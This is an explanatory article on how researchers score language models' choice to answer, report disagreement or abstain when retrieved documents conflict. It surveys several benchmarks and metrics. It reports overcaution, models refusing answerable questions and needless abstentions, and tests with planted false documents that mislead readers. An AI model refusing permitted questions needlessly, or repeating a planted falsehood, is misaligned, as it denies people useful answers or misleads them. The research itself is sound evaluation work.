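# Measuring calibrated abstention when retrieved documents contradict each other

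## Readers, retrieved documents and the choice to abstain

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents about a question and gives them to a language model, so that the model does not have to rely only on what it learned in training. The search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude work this way. When the documents contradict each other, the model can pick an answer, report the disagreement or decline to answer. Researchers need a way to score how well it makes that choice.

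When a person asks a question, a search step ranks documents by how closely they match it and keeps the top few. The system pastes those documents into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model, called the reader in this role, writes a response. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, for instance, Park and Lee (2024) used a model to turn questions and Wikipedia passages into lists of numbers, then kept the five passages closest to each question. They write the process as p(y|q) = p(y|d,q) · p(d|q), where q is the question, d the set of documents and y the response. The factor p(d|q) belongs to the search step and p(y|d,q) to the reader. Abstention happens only in the reader, which has no control over which documents it receives.

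A reader rarely gets whole documents. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) took up to ten Google results per question and gave the reader each page's URL, title, search snippet, date if available, and most relevant 512-token passage (a token is a word or part of a word). Some apparent disagreements between documents arise because the reader sees only these excerpts.

### Disagreement, memory and missing answers

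People often use "conflicting information" to describe several different situations. In a contradiction, the retrieved documents support answers to the question that cannot all be true. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from a conflict between the documents and what the model learned in training, as does *Memory vs. Context?* (2026). In the second kind of conflict, the documents may all agree with each other. The survey identifies two main causes of this kind: the world changed after training ended, or someone put false information into the documents. A reader that always relies on the documents handles changes in the world well but handles false information badly.

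Retrieved documents also often lack the answer. In four sets of test questions, Park and Lee found that for 24% to 35% of questions, none of the top five passages contained the answer's wording. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define documents as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in them, whether or not that answer is true. Their ideal reader answers correctly when the documents and its own knowledge together allow it, and otherwise abstains or asks for more. They also count documents with contradictory information as insufficient, so a reader's score on "insufficient" documents can mix how it handles missing answers with how it handles contradictions, which call for different skills.

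In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) the same questions with different sets of passages and told them to abstain if the passages held too little information. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When the passages included a planted document altered to support a false answer, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. No other passage contradicted it, so the models could have detected it only from their own memory. These models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the percentages should not be applied to those, but the study does establish that success at noticing a missing answer is no evidence of success at noticing a false one.

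### Four responses to one question

One of the 458 questions in CONFLICTS, a test set built by Cattan and colleagues, asks when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out. One retrieved page gives a premiere on April 4, 2017 and a finale on May 30. Another gives May 30, 2017 as the release date. A reader can give one answer, hedge by marking its answer as uncertain, write a two-sided answer that reports both dates and says the sources disagree, or abstain by declining to answer. The table shows these responses alongside two common automatic checks, with April 4 as the reference answer.

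| Response | Example | Identical to the reference? | Contains the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, right | April 4, 2017 | yes | yes |
| One answer, wrong | May 30, 2017 | no | no |
| Hedge | Probably April 4, 2017, but I am not sure | no | yes |
| Two-sided answer | The sources disagree: one gives April 4, 2017, another May 30, 2017 | no | yes |
| Abstention | I cannot tell from these documents | no | no |

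Definitions of abstention vary. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the topic, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and conflicting conclusions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also counts responses that communicate uncertainty or caveats instead of answering directly. Under definitions this wide, the last three rows of the table can all count as abstention, and a reported "abstention rate" may be a poor measure of how often a reader declines to answer.

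Researchers also disagree about which response to count as correct. In the *Prison Break* case, Cattan and colleagues want the plain answer, April 4, because the other page is wrong. Its date, May 30, is the one the first page gives for the finale, which may explain the error. They fail a response that states both dates as fact, even though one is right. For other kinds of disagreement, they want a response that gives several answers or sides. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reuses the same 458 questions but counts "I don't know" as correct for 230 of them, where the original test calls for a fuller response. A reader that answered "I don't know" to those 230, about half the questions, would pass them under the 2026 scheme and fail them under the original.

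### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy is the share of questions that a reader gets right, and the last two columns of the table compute it in two ways. Both give zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a reader can raise its accuracy with a lucky guess but never by abstaining. Yet the wrong answer "May 30, 2017" leaves a person with a false belief, while someone who sees "I cannot tell" knows to look further. Joren and colleagues distinguish the two by sorting responses into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

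Search can make models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones, a harm that measuring accuracy alone would miss. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concern the unknown, rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while the share of correct abstentions on the other half fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Seven others lost between 0.3 and 5.9 points and Kimi-K2 gained half a point, so most of the models got worse at abstaining, but by less than the average suggests.

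Joren and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no documents and on 18.6% when it had some. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the share fell from 84.1% to 52%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Retrieval is meant to cause some of that drop, since documents turn unanswerable questions into answerable ones. But wrong answers also replaced some of the abstentions.

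Counting abstentions alone has the opposite flaw, because it rewards models that decline too often. Among the 7-billion-parameter models that Park and Lee tested, Gemma replied "unanswerable" to 52.41% of the unanswerable questions in one set, against 2.8% for Llama 2. But Gemma also gave that reply to 28.59% of the questions whose answers did appear in the passages, against 0.7% for Llama 2, so some of Gemma's apparent skill was just a general tendency to decline.

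A program cannot easily recognise every wording of a refusal or a hedge, so many studies use a judge model, a language model that classifies or grades another model's responses. Judge models also make mistakes. They agreed with human labels 84% of the time in the study by Xie and colleagues, 88% in Kirichenko and colleagues and 89% in Cattan and colleagues. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of models that carry out tasks, the judge differed from the human majority on only 4 of 200 responses, all of which it labelled as abstentions when the majority did not.

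### What "calibrated" adds

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and results. If a reader attaches 70% confidence to a hundred answers and about seventy of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibrated abstention applies this idea to the decision whether to answer. The reader should abstain when, and only when, its chance of being right is below a threshold that depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

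Wen and colleagues describe the usual method, which estimates the model's confidence in its response and withholds the response if the estimate falls below a threshold. Joren and colleagues built a version for retrieved documents. They asked commercial models for their two most likely answers with a probability for each, and had a separate model label the documents as sufficient or not. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) used the top answer's probability and the label to predict whether the answer was wrong, and the system abstained when the resulting score fell below a cutoff. Among the questions the system still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10% for models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families.

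The benefit of abstaining depends on which questions a reader skips. Suppose a reader would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and it abstains on 30. If it picks those 30 at random, it can expect to answer 49 questions correctly and 21 wrongly, so its answers are no more reliable than before. If it picks the 30 where its confidence is lowest, and 25 of those would have been errors, it gives 65 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Coverage, the share of questions answered, is 70% in both cases, but selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, falls from 30% to about 7%.

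Calibration in the narrow sense does not guarantee that a reader will abstain on the right questions. A reader that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which questions to skip. For that, confidence also has to be higher where the reader is right than where it is wrong.

Calibrated abstention is hard when documents contradict each other, because the contradiction alone does not determine how confident the reader should be. In the *Prison Break* case, the finale date explains the stray May 30, and a reader that notices this has good reason to answer. If the two pages had given only dates, were equally authoritative, and the reader's memory didn't help, neither date would deserve much more than even odds. A rule of abstaining whenever documents disagree would treat both cases alike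 and needlessly withhold the answer in the first.

### How often retrieved pages disagree

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) give the most direct estimate of how often retrieved documents conflict, in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*. They took 1,510 questions that an earlier dataset, AmbigQA, had marked as unambiguous, retrieved up to ten Google results for each, and paid crowdworkers to check whether different results led to different answers. In the resulting dataset, QACC, about 25% of the questions had conflicting answers, and these had an average of 2.47 distinct answers. The 25% is a share of questions, not of pages, though later papers are sometimes imprecise about this. Setiawan, for example, cites it as a quarter of "web-retrieved contexts".

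The quarter is a rough estimate, because the workers saw search snippets rather than full pages and only one worker labelled each question. When one of the researchers relabelled 50 questions, agreement on whether a conflict existed was moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The definition of conflict was also deliberately looser than logical contradiction, requiring only two different answers. Cattan and colleagues describe a question about when Toyota "first" came, for which the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. Some of QACC's conflicts may also disappear when the full pages are read, and the workers will have missed others that appear only outside the snippets.

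A different method gives a much lower figure. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia, used a search agent to flag possible contradictions, and confirmed by hand that 23 of the facts (3.3%) contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. This is a lower bound, since the agent can miss cases. They also found that 4.0% of answers in AmbigQA, the source of QACC's questions, contradict other Wikipedia content. Questions from the same source therefore yield 4% if one searches a single edited encyclopedia for contradictions of the accepted answer, and 25% if one compares the top results from the open web. The higher figure is more relevant to a system that searches the web, with the reservations above.

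Benchmarks cannot show how often retrieved documents conflict in ordinary use, because their designers collect disputes on purpose. In CONFLICTS, 65% of the questions count as conflicting, and Cattan and colleagues warn that this reflects their choice of questions. That share includes 115 questions whose answers differ but are compatible. Excluding them leaves 182 of 458 questions, or 40%. Semnani and colleagues found contradictions in 3.3% of their random sample, but filtering for likely contradictions raised the share to 34.7% in their benchmark.

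The proportion of questions with conflicting documents changes what a score means in use. Suppose a reader abstains on 80% of the questions with conflicting documents, always rightly, and on 10% of the rest, always needlessly. On a test with 65% conflicts, about 6% of its abstentions are needless. For the same reader, that share rises to 27% at QACC's conflict rate of 25%, and to 75% at a rate of 4%.

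## Which response is correct for each kind of contradiction

The last calculation counted every abstention on conflicting documents as correct, but many researchers would not. In CONFLICTS, whose 458 questions several later studies reuse, abstention is never the correct response, while other tests require it for much the same evidence. A low score can therefore mean that a reader handled a contradiction badly, or only that it followed a different convention from the labelers.

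### The five categories of CONFLICTS

Cattan and colleagues sort questions by why the retrieved documents differ, and pair each category with the response they think a person would typically give.

| Category | Example | Response called for | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One page says the Titanic sailed on April 10, 1912, another says April 1912 | Answer directly, without doubts or alternatives | 161 |
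| Complementary information | "CI" in police work can mean confidential informant or circle inspector | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Pages disagree on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | Pages count 35, 37 or 38 countries that recognise same-sex marriage | Prefer the newest information; mentioning older figures is optional | 62 |
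| Misinformation | One page gives the wrong release date for a season of *Prison Break* | Ignore the wrong page and answer from reliable ones | 5 |

Complementary answers can all be true, so only the last three categories are contradictions. To tell complementary information from conflicting opinions, the annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with every answer. A person can accept both meanings of "CI" but can't consistently believe that paracetamol both is and is not more effective than a placebo.

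None of the five responses is a plain abstention, partly because Cattan and colleagues dropped 18 questions from the set for which the search had returned nothing relevant. Abstaining would have been the obvious response to those questions. A reader that abstained on all the remaining questions would fail every one, and a reader with a perfect score might still fail to abstain when it should.

Each question comes with an average of 9.2 Google results. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled every question separately and resolved disagreements by discussion, and a third expert reviewed the outcome. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted an answer from each search result as an optional hint, so the annotators didn't have to read every page in full. They could also label a conflict "other" but never did, which is some evidence that the five categories cover what a search engine returns.

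Five cases of misinformation are too few to support a percentage, and Cattan and colleagues pool them with the outdated cases when they report results. They suggest that search engines demote misleading pages, so few reach the top ten. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) created more cases by taking 96 questions without a conflict and rewriting one search result for each to state a plausible wrong answer. When asked to name the category, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose misinformation for 52% of the altered sets and reported no conflict for 28%.

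### How well readers match the expected response

Cattan and colleagues gave models from 2024 and 2025 an ordinary prompt containing the question and the search results, then used a judge model to assess whether each response followed the expected behaviour. The share of responses that did so ranged from 59.4% for Gemma 3 27B to 68.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering. Many of the failures were in how the response presented the answer. On the 228 questions with a single right answer, Gemini in thinking mode included that answer 90.8% of the time, but it responded to these kinds of question as expected only 74% to 78% of the time.

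When the researchers added the true category to the prompt, adherence rose by 24 points on average, to between 87.6% and 90.6%. When the models had to predict the category first, the average gain was only 9 points. They predicted it correctly only 53.1% to 65.3% of the time.

The averages hide large differences between categories. These are the percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode:

| Category | Ordinary prompt | True category supplied | Model predicts the category, then answers | One prompt lists all categories |
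|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 | 87.9 | 73.3 | 69.8 |
| Outdated or misinformation | 74.2 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 78.8 |
| No conflict | 78.4 | 90.1 | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 94.7 | 83.3 | 78.1 |

The lowest figure, 36.2%, is for contested questions. Cattan and colleagues read 40 of this model's failures and found that on such questions it gave only one viewpoint, or gave several but strongly favoured one. When the documents agreed or were just out of date, it often made the opposite mistake, hedging or listing several possible answers.

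A prompt that tells the model to look for conflict reduces one-sided answers but makes hedging worse. On questions without a conflict, adherence fell by 3.7 points with a two-step method, in which the model predicted the category first, and by 7.4 points when a single prompt listed all the categories. These drops amount to roughly 6 and 12 questions out of 161, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The two-step method raises adherence by 37.1 points on contested questions. Counting only these two kinds of question, it therefore lowers overall adherence once there are more than ten questions without a conflict for every contested one. For the single prompt, the threshold is about 4.5 to one. The ratio in CONFLICTS is 1.4 to one, but ordinary search traffic could well exceed both thresholds.

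How far to trust the absolute numbers is another matter. Khatri and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in October 2026 on 406 of the questions. They again used Gemini 2.5 Flash (with thinking off) as both reader and judge, and got much higher scores:

| Information given to the reader | Cattan and colleagues | Khatri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No category | 65.7% | 87.9% |
| Predicted category | 75.1% | 91.6% |
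| True category | 88.0% | 95.3% |

Khatri and colleagues attribute the difference to a more lenient judge. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, supplying the true category still improved results by 5.7 points, but supplying a predicted category did not help. Their main judge agreed with the human majority on 92% of a sample of 100 responses, but about 90% of the responses followed the expected behaviour, so a judge that passed every response would have agreed nearly as often.

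With a different judge, knowing the true category still helps, but the results no longer support the claim that models of 2025 respond wrongly to a third of such questions. Khatri and colleagues gave the reader a description of the expected response along with the category, so some of the gain came from telling the reader how its response would be graded.

Newer models are somewhat better at naming the category. On the same 406 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 70.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 61.3%. More thinking lowered the newer model's accuracy slightly, to 66.7%. The pages' publication dates made no measurable difference, even for outdated information. Khatri and colleagues think the models recognise old pages by their wording, such as "former" or "as of".

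### CATS, and what its abstention labels mark

A test that never rewards abstention cannot measure whether a reader abstains well. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, whose 2026 version is the one described here, keep the five categories and add questions on which the reader should decline. Their scoring framework, the Conflict-Aware Trust Score or CATS, has four components:

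- Grounded Refusal: whether the reader answered when the documents allowed it and abstained when they did not.
- Behaviour Adherence: whether the response followed the policy for its category.
- Factual Grounding: the share of claims that a suitable document supports and that the response cites to it.
- Single-Truth Recall: whether the response adopts the reference answer as its own conclusion. Listing it as one possibility among several does not count.

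The test has 736 questions, and the reader should answer 608 and abstain on 128. A reader that never abstained would make the right decision on 83% of the questions, so Mishra and colleagues report Refusal F1 instead. Refusal F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the reader's abstentions that were right and recall R is the share of the 128 questions on which it abstained.

The researchers tested four open models released in 2023 and 2024: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Before training, none scored above 0.429 with any of three prompts. The best result came from the smaller Qwen model, which correctly abstained on 81 of the 128 questions but also abstained on 169 of the 608 it should have answered. The researchers then trained each model on 862 examples to judge every document and name the category of conflict before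 answering or abstaining. After training, every model scored at least 0.826. With the longest prompt, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 126 of the 128 and on 18 of the 608.

Most of this improvement did not require training on the written reasoning. With the shortest prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.015 before training, 0.796 after training on final answers alone, and 0.934 after training on the full reasoning. Prompting could also achieve more than 0.429, as Mistral-7B scored 0.525 without training when its prompt included worked examples.

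But these scores are weak evidence of how well systems abstain on contradictions, because the documents for these questions lack the answer. Two reviewers judged the evidence insufficient for all 128 questions. A panel of language models that did not see the abstention labels found that 3.6% of the documents for these questions supported an answer, compared with 39.3% for the other questions. Mishra and colleagues also say that a system which refuses whenever sources disagree is no better than one that answers with false confidence.

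Mishra and colleagues classify 304 questions as conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation. They expect an answer to 278 of these and an abstention on the other 26. A model that abstained on exactly these 304 questions would get a Refusal F1 of 0.12, well below the untrained Qwen model's score. The increase from 0.429 to 0.826 is therefore evidence that training helps small models detect when the documents don't support an answer.

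Even that conclusion is uncertain, because a model could learn to recognise the source of the abstention questions instead of the missing evidence. All 128 questions come from one earlier resource, Trust-Align, which also supplied abstention examples for the training set, and their documents keep that resource's format for web addresses. Mishra and colleagues did find that when trained models wrongly declined questions from other sources, those questions tended to have fewer supporting documents. This suggests that the models learned something about support, but it does not show how much of the gain came from recognising the source.

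CATS also differs from CONFLICTS in what it requires within a category. For misinformation, Cattan and colleagues accept a plain correct answer, such as "April 4, 2017" for the *Prison Break* question. Mishra and colleagues also want the response to correct the false claim and briefly explain why it is wrong. For outdated information, they require the response to point out which sources are old, which Cattan and colleagues make optional. When the CATS judges scored responses against these policies, their agreement with human reviewers on Behaviour Adherence was moderate overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.41) and close to chance on misinformation (0.15).

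### One question under different rules

Other researchers want the reader to abstain when documents contradict each other. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) call for abstention when credible sources conflict on the fact in question. Setiawan calls for it even when no other document contradicts a planted one. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) allows the reader either to abstain or to point out the contradiction explicitly.

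In one *RefusalBench* example, the question is what year a treaty was signed. An archive gives 1918, a history book gives 1919, and the documents contain no other evidence about the date. For Cattan and colleagues, the right response depends on why the sources differ. If historians disagree about the date, the case belongs under conflicting opinions, a category that explicitly includes a lack of historical consensus. If the book is simply mistaken, the case belongs under misinformation.

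| Rule | "I cannot tell from these documents" | "The sources disagree: 1918 or 1919" | "1918" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain (Muhamed and colleagues) | right | wrong | wrong |
| Abstain or point out the contradiction (*LIT-RAGBench*) | right | right | wrong |
| Report both sides (Cattan and colleagues, if historians disagree) | wrong | right | wrong |
| Reject the false source (Cattan and colleagues, if the book is wrong) | wrong | wrong | right |

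Each response is right under at least one rule and wrong under at least two. The last two rows also show a difficulty with labelling contradictions by cause. Both rows have the same two documents, and nothing in them reveals whether the book contains an error or reflects a dispute. An annotator can find out by looking up the treaty, but a reader restricted to the documents has to guess.

The same thing has happened to real test questions. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* accepts "I don't know" for the 230 complementary and contested questions in CONFLICTS, half of which involve no contradiction. Under that scheme, a reader that explained both meanings of "CI" would be marked wrong for a complete and true answer.

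Even with an agreed rule, someone still has to decide whether a hedge counts as abstention or as an answer. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, includes a system that tended to hedge on unanswerable questions. That system appears to abstain correctly if hedges count as abstention, but to answer confidently without support if they count as answers. The judge model's label for abstention matched the human verdict on only 45 of 80 responses to unanswerable questions, while fixed rules matched it on 67.

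### What speaks for each rule

Abstention is most justified when nothing in the documents favours either answer and a wrong answer would do harm. Muhamed and colleagues forbid the reader model to use outside knowledge, so it cannot break the tie over the treaty. Abstention also suits a system that passes its answer to another program, since a database field for the year cannot hold two conflicting answers.

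A bare refusal, though, can withhold the most useful information the model found. In another *RefusalBench* example, one sentence calls a toy safe for toddlers while the manual says it is not safe for children under three. The correct response in the benchmark is a refusal code with no other text, but a parent would be better served by hearing about the manual's warning.

A two-sided answer gives the parent that information. It also fits questions of value or unsettled research, where there may be no single answer to withhold. Cattan and colleagues drew here on earlier work such as WikiContradict, a test built from contradictory Wikipedia passages. But a two-sided answer can make a poor source look as good as a strong one. Cattan and colleagues fail a response that reports 258 visitors to the International Space Station as of May 2022 and adds that other sources say more than 260, because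 the first figure is only old. The response they accept gives 279 as of March 2024 and identifies the lower numbers as earlier counts. A reader that always reported both sides would leave the person to work out that the lower numbers were older.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, argue for committing to one answer even when studies truly disagree. They gave models sets of two to four research abstracts and asked questions such as how one hormone affects another. For 780 of the 3,602 questions, the abstracts oppose each other and nothing in them explains the difference. The model must still choose one main conclusion, justify it from the evidence, and mention the opposing findings as limitations. They instruct the judge to fail an abstention "even if scientifically defensible".

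The reason is that studies differ in strength. A randomised trial in patients should outweigh a preliminary laboratory result, and someone who consults a research assistant wants to be told that it does. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions on which two reviewers agreed that the evidence supported the chosen answer. They say that one conclusion was clearly better supported in these conflicts.

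Even when told the category and the rule, the eight models matched the reviewers' conclusion on only 4.1% to 33.9% of the 780 questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, and GPT-6.1 Terra scored 19.1%. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning switched off and Gemini at its minimal reasoning setting, so both might do better in normal use. Across all eight models, 69% of the failures were responses that favored no conclusion.

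The newer models' other failures raise doubts about the rule. In 42% of Gemini's failures, according to an automated classification, the model chose a different conclusion that one of the supplied abstracts supported. Counting those as acceptable would raise its score from 34% to about 62%. For instance, on whether a gene variant affects the risk of colorectal cancer, the reviewers chose "increased risk", while Gemini chose "reduced risk" and cited one of the abstracts, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). The reviewers may have weighed the evidence better, but a model that gives a reason for taking the other side of an open dispute has not clearly made an error.

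Telling the models the category and the rule raised the share of responses that made a justified choice from 6.3% to 17.1%. But it lowered by 3.8 points the share whose claims were supported by the abstracts, and by 6.0 points the share that were internally consistent. Under pressure to choose, some models invented a reason for their preference, or withdrew the preference when they listed the limitations.

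These rules mostly agree that a reader should answer when the documents themselves make it possible to resolve the contradiction. Muhamed and colleagues want an answer when official records name Paris as the capital of France and a blog names Lyon. Cattan and colleagues want the newer figure when the count has changed. Zhang and colleagues want a single answer when studies differ because they used different cells, provided the question specifies which cells. A reader that abstains in any of these cases has missed something in the documents, so the abstention can fairly be counted as needless.

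The disagreement is mainly over cases like the treaty, where the documents give little or no reason to prefer one answer. The best response then depends on what the person needs and how much harm an error would do, and test questions seldom specify either. A student writing an essay should probably hear both dates. A clerk who must enter a single year in a legal register may be better off with no answer than with one that has a 50% chance of being wrong.

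In such cases, a test measures ability only if the reader knows which convention applies. Muhamed and colleagues put their refusal codes, with conditions for using them, in the prompt. *Cognitive Pairwise Training* did not reveal the category in its prompt for the CONFLICTS questions, so a reader that gave a careful two-sided answer could lose the point even if it had understood the documents correctly.

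## Counting missed and needless abstentions

Once a test specifies which questions a reader should abstain on, we can score the reader's abstentions by counting. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the documents cannot settle 40 of them. The reader abstains on 30 of those 40 and on 6 of the other 60.

| | Reader abstained | Reader answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should abstain | 30 (correct abstentions) | 10 (missed abstentions) | 40 |
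| Should answer | 6 (needless abstentions) | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The reader abstained on 36 questions, and 30 of those abstentions were correct, so its abstention precision is 30/36, or 0.83. It should have abstained on 40 questions, so its abstention recall is 30/40, or 0.75. F1, calculated with the CATS formula, 2PR/(P + R), is 0.79.

From the table, the missed-abstention rate is 10/40, or 25%, and the needless-abstention rate is 6/60, or 10%. Many papers call these the missed refusal rate and the false refusal rate.

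### How the mix of questions changes F1

A reader that always abstains has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of questions that the documents cannot settle. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.57 when 40 of the 100 questions are unsettled and 0.89 when 80 are.

The reader in the table gains less from the change. With the same error rates on the second test, it would abstain on 60 of the 80 unsettled questions and 2 of the other 20, for an F1 of 0.85, so a reader that never answers would score higher. At these error rates, the reader that never answers scores higher whenever more than about 72 of the 100 questions are unsettled.

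An F1 score therefore means little without the share of unsettled questions, and F1 scores from tests with different shares are not comparable. The two error rates don't depend on that share because each uses only one row of the table. They have to be reported together, though, because a system that always abstains has a missed-abstention rate of zero and a needless-abstention rate of 100%.

### What the counts leave out

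The 54 answers in the table count as successes whether or not they are right, so a reader could get every one of them wrong and keep its F1 of 0.79. The table also has no place for a response that declines and then answers anyway, which the survey by Wen and colleagues calls partial abstention. *MARO* notes that most benchmarks treat abstention as yes-or-no, so such a response has to go into one column or the other.

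The labels can also be wrong. A search system may find a document that the labellers never saw, and a reader's correct answer from that document would count as a missed abstention. If this explained 5 of the 10 missed abstentions in the example, the true rate would be 14% instead of 25%. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) collects evidence that this problem occurs in practice. In TyDi QA, an older multilingual question set, failed searches account for 50% to 74% of the questions marked unanswerable.

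Recall also depends on how the system searches, so a recall figure describes the reader and its search system together. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measured how often readers correctly declined questions about unfamiliar entities. The questions did not involve contradictions. Across 40 model configurations, the average was 17.1% without documents, 56.4% with a single search and 46.4% when the system could search repeatedly. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search, then searched again, found a passage about a different entity and answered from it. Repeated searching also gives the reader more text, and that may explain the drop rather than the follow-up searches themselves.

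The table also counts an abstention as needless, and therefore as an error, when the reader would have answered the question wrongly, even though abstaining did no harm. A fairer count would include only questions that the reader can answer correctly when it tries, and Setiawan's study uses a count of this kind.

### The same questions with good, missing and false evidence

Setiawan used GRAB-RAG (August 2026), a test with four conditions and five passages in each. The questions are the same in every condition, so any change in how often a reader abstains must come from the passages.

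| Condition | The five passages | Response called for |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | All support the right answer, with repeats where few such passages exist | Answer |
| Degraded | Three support the right answer, two are on the topic but lack it | Answer |
| Missing | All are on the topic but lack the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One planted document, four on the topic that lack the answer | Abstain |

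A program made each planted document by finding the right answer in a genuine passage and replacing it with a plausible wrong answer of the same type. In a passage on Mount Etna, for example, it changed the date of the last eruption from 16 March 2017 to 16 March 1997. The questions came from two existing datasets, 500 from Natural Questions, which mostly asks for single facts, and 500 from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two passages. The program completed a swap for 532 of the 1,000 questions. Some swaps were broken, such as one that replaced the Dutch Empire with a brewery. Setiawan checked 200 by hand and found that 13% were broken.

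Setiawan ran each of the three readers, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, under five policies. Three of the policies differ only in the prompt. One gives no guidance on abstaining, one tells the model to abstain if the passages hold too little information, and one tells it to reason first about whether they hold enough.

The other two policies add a check against the model's memory. In the conflict check, the model answers once with the passages and once from memory. If it is at least 50% confident in the answer from memory and the two answers share too few words, the system abstains. In the entailment check, a separate model checks whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory, and the system abstains if one does.

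Setiawan's first error measure, Hallucination-when-Should-Abstain, is the missed-abstention rate. It counts any answer in the missing or misleading condition as a failure, even a correct one. The second, False Abstention Cost, is the needless-abstention rate on questions the model can answer, which Setiawan defines as those the same model got right with supportive passages and the explicit instruction to abstain. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models and two datasets.

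| Policy | Missed abstentions, misleading | Needless abstentions, supportive | Needless abstentions, degraded | Share answered, supportive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 91.7 |
| Explicit instruction | 41.6 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 79.3 |
| Reason first | 37.8 | 5.3 | 11.5 | 78.5 |
| Conflict check | 13.3 | 49.8 | 55.7 | 33.4 |
| Entailment check | 14.0 | 31.0 | 51.4 | 54.7 |

With the explicit instruction, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing. The 41.6% for misleading passages is an average of rates ranging from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. All three models did better on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing a name there often breaks the link between two facts, so the models may notice an inconsistency in the text without knowing that the answer is false.

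Phi had the fewest missed abstentions, but it also answered fewer questions when the passages were supportive. After adjusting for this, Setiawan found that all three models answered about half of the misleading cases, so most of Phi's advantage came from a general tendency to abstain.

The conflict check reduced missed abstentions from 41.6% to 13.3% but raised needless abstentions on supportive passages from 0 to 49.8%. The starting figure is zero by construction, because Setiawan selected only questions the model had answered under the explicit instruction. The definition therefore also leaves out correct answers that the models withdrew because of the instruction itself. Compared with no guidance, the instruction led the models to withdraw 378 answers in the supportive condition, 173 of which had been right. In the degraded condition, which gives a fairer comparison, the conflict check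 raised needless abstentions from 8.7% to 55.7%.

Even so, the check did better than chance. Withholding answers at random would have cut missed abstentions from 41.6% to 13.3% only if about 68% of all answers were withheld, and so about 68% of the good ones. The conflict check withheld about 50% of the good answers and the entailment check 31%, for nearly the same reduction. Neither check improved how well the models' confidence predicted which answers were right, as measured by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

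The checks cause many needless abstentions mainly because these models answer so few questions correctly from memory. Without passages, they answered only 12% of the 532 questions correctly, yet their average stated confidence when they answered was about 91%. The system often rejected a correct passage because it contradicted a wrong answer that the model had given with high confidence. Setiawan tested this explanation on Llama and Natural Questions by giving the entailment check the true answer in place of the model's answer from memory. Needless abstentions in the supportive condition fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while missed abstentions stayed at about 7%. A real system has no access to the true answer, but the same check might cause far fewer needless abstentions in a model that answers more accurately from memory. Setiawan did not test larger models.

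As Setiawan acknowledges, GRAB-RAG does not test documents that contradict each other, because no other passage disputes the planted one. Even the "conflict check" compares a document with the model's memory, not with another document.

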